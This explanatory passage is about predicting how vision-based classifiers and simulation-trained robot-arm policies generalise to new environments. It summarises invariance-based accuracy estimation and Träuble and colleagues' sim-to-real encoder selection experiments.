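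Unlabelled images from the new environment may offer an easier way to predict performance there. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, rotated test images or removed their colour, then measured how well a classifier's predictions agreed before and after the change, taking its confidence into account. This score had a strong linear relationship with accuracy, both across different classifiers and across different test sets for a single classifier. Researchers could therefore use it to identify which test sets a classifier would find difficult without labelling the images.

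A similar check for the robot arm would be to photograph the puck on several new tables, alter the colours of each photograph, and measure how much the policy's action changes. This would not require measuring the puck's position or reproducing the scene on a familiar table. But the alterations must not change the correct action. Rotating a photograph usually doesn't change the name of the object in it, but it changes the direction in which an arm should push. A policy that always took the same action would also pass, so the check is useful only for agents that already perform well in training.

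Träuble and colleagues provide the best evidence that a measurement in one new environment can predict performance in another. They tested 960 of their reaching policies, trained in simulation, on a real robot with a red cube, without further training. Policies that had handled new colours well in simulation tended to do better on the robot, as did policies whose encoders had supported accurate state predictions on those colours. The correlation was stronger still when the state predictor was tested on real images, but that requires labelled photographs from the robot.

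They then chose 50 policies whose encoders had scored well on real images and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies placed the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube on average. This is a good result for policies trained only in simulation, but without a comparison group of low-scoring policies, it doesn't show how much the selection helped. For pushing, they show successful examples on the real robot but report no success rate.

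State prediction also takes little enough computing to use before training a policy. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computing as training the state predictor, and learning to push it took about ten times as much as reaching. A developer could test many candidate encoders on a few labelled images from validation tables and train policies only on the best. The choice will be more reliable if the validation tables differ from the training tables in the same ways the final table does. Good results on new colours, for instance, are weak evidence of how an agent will perform with a video playing behind the arm.
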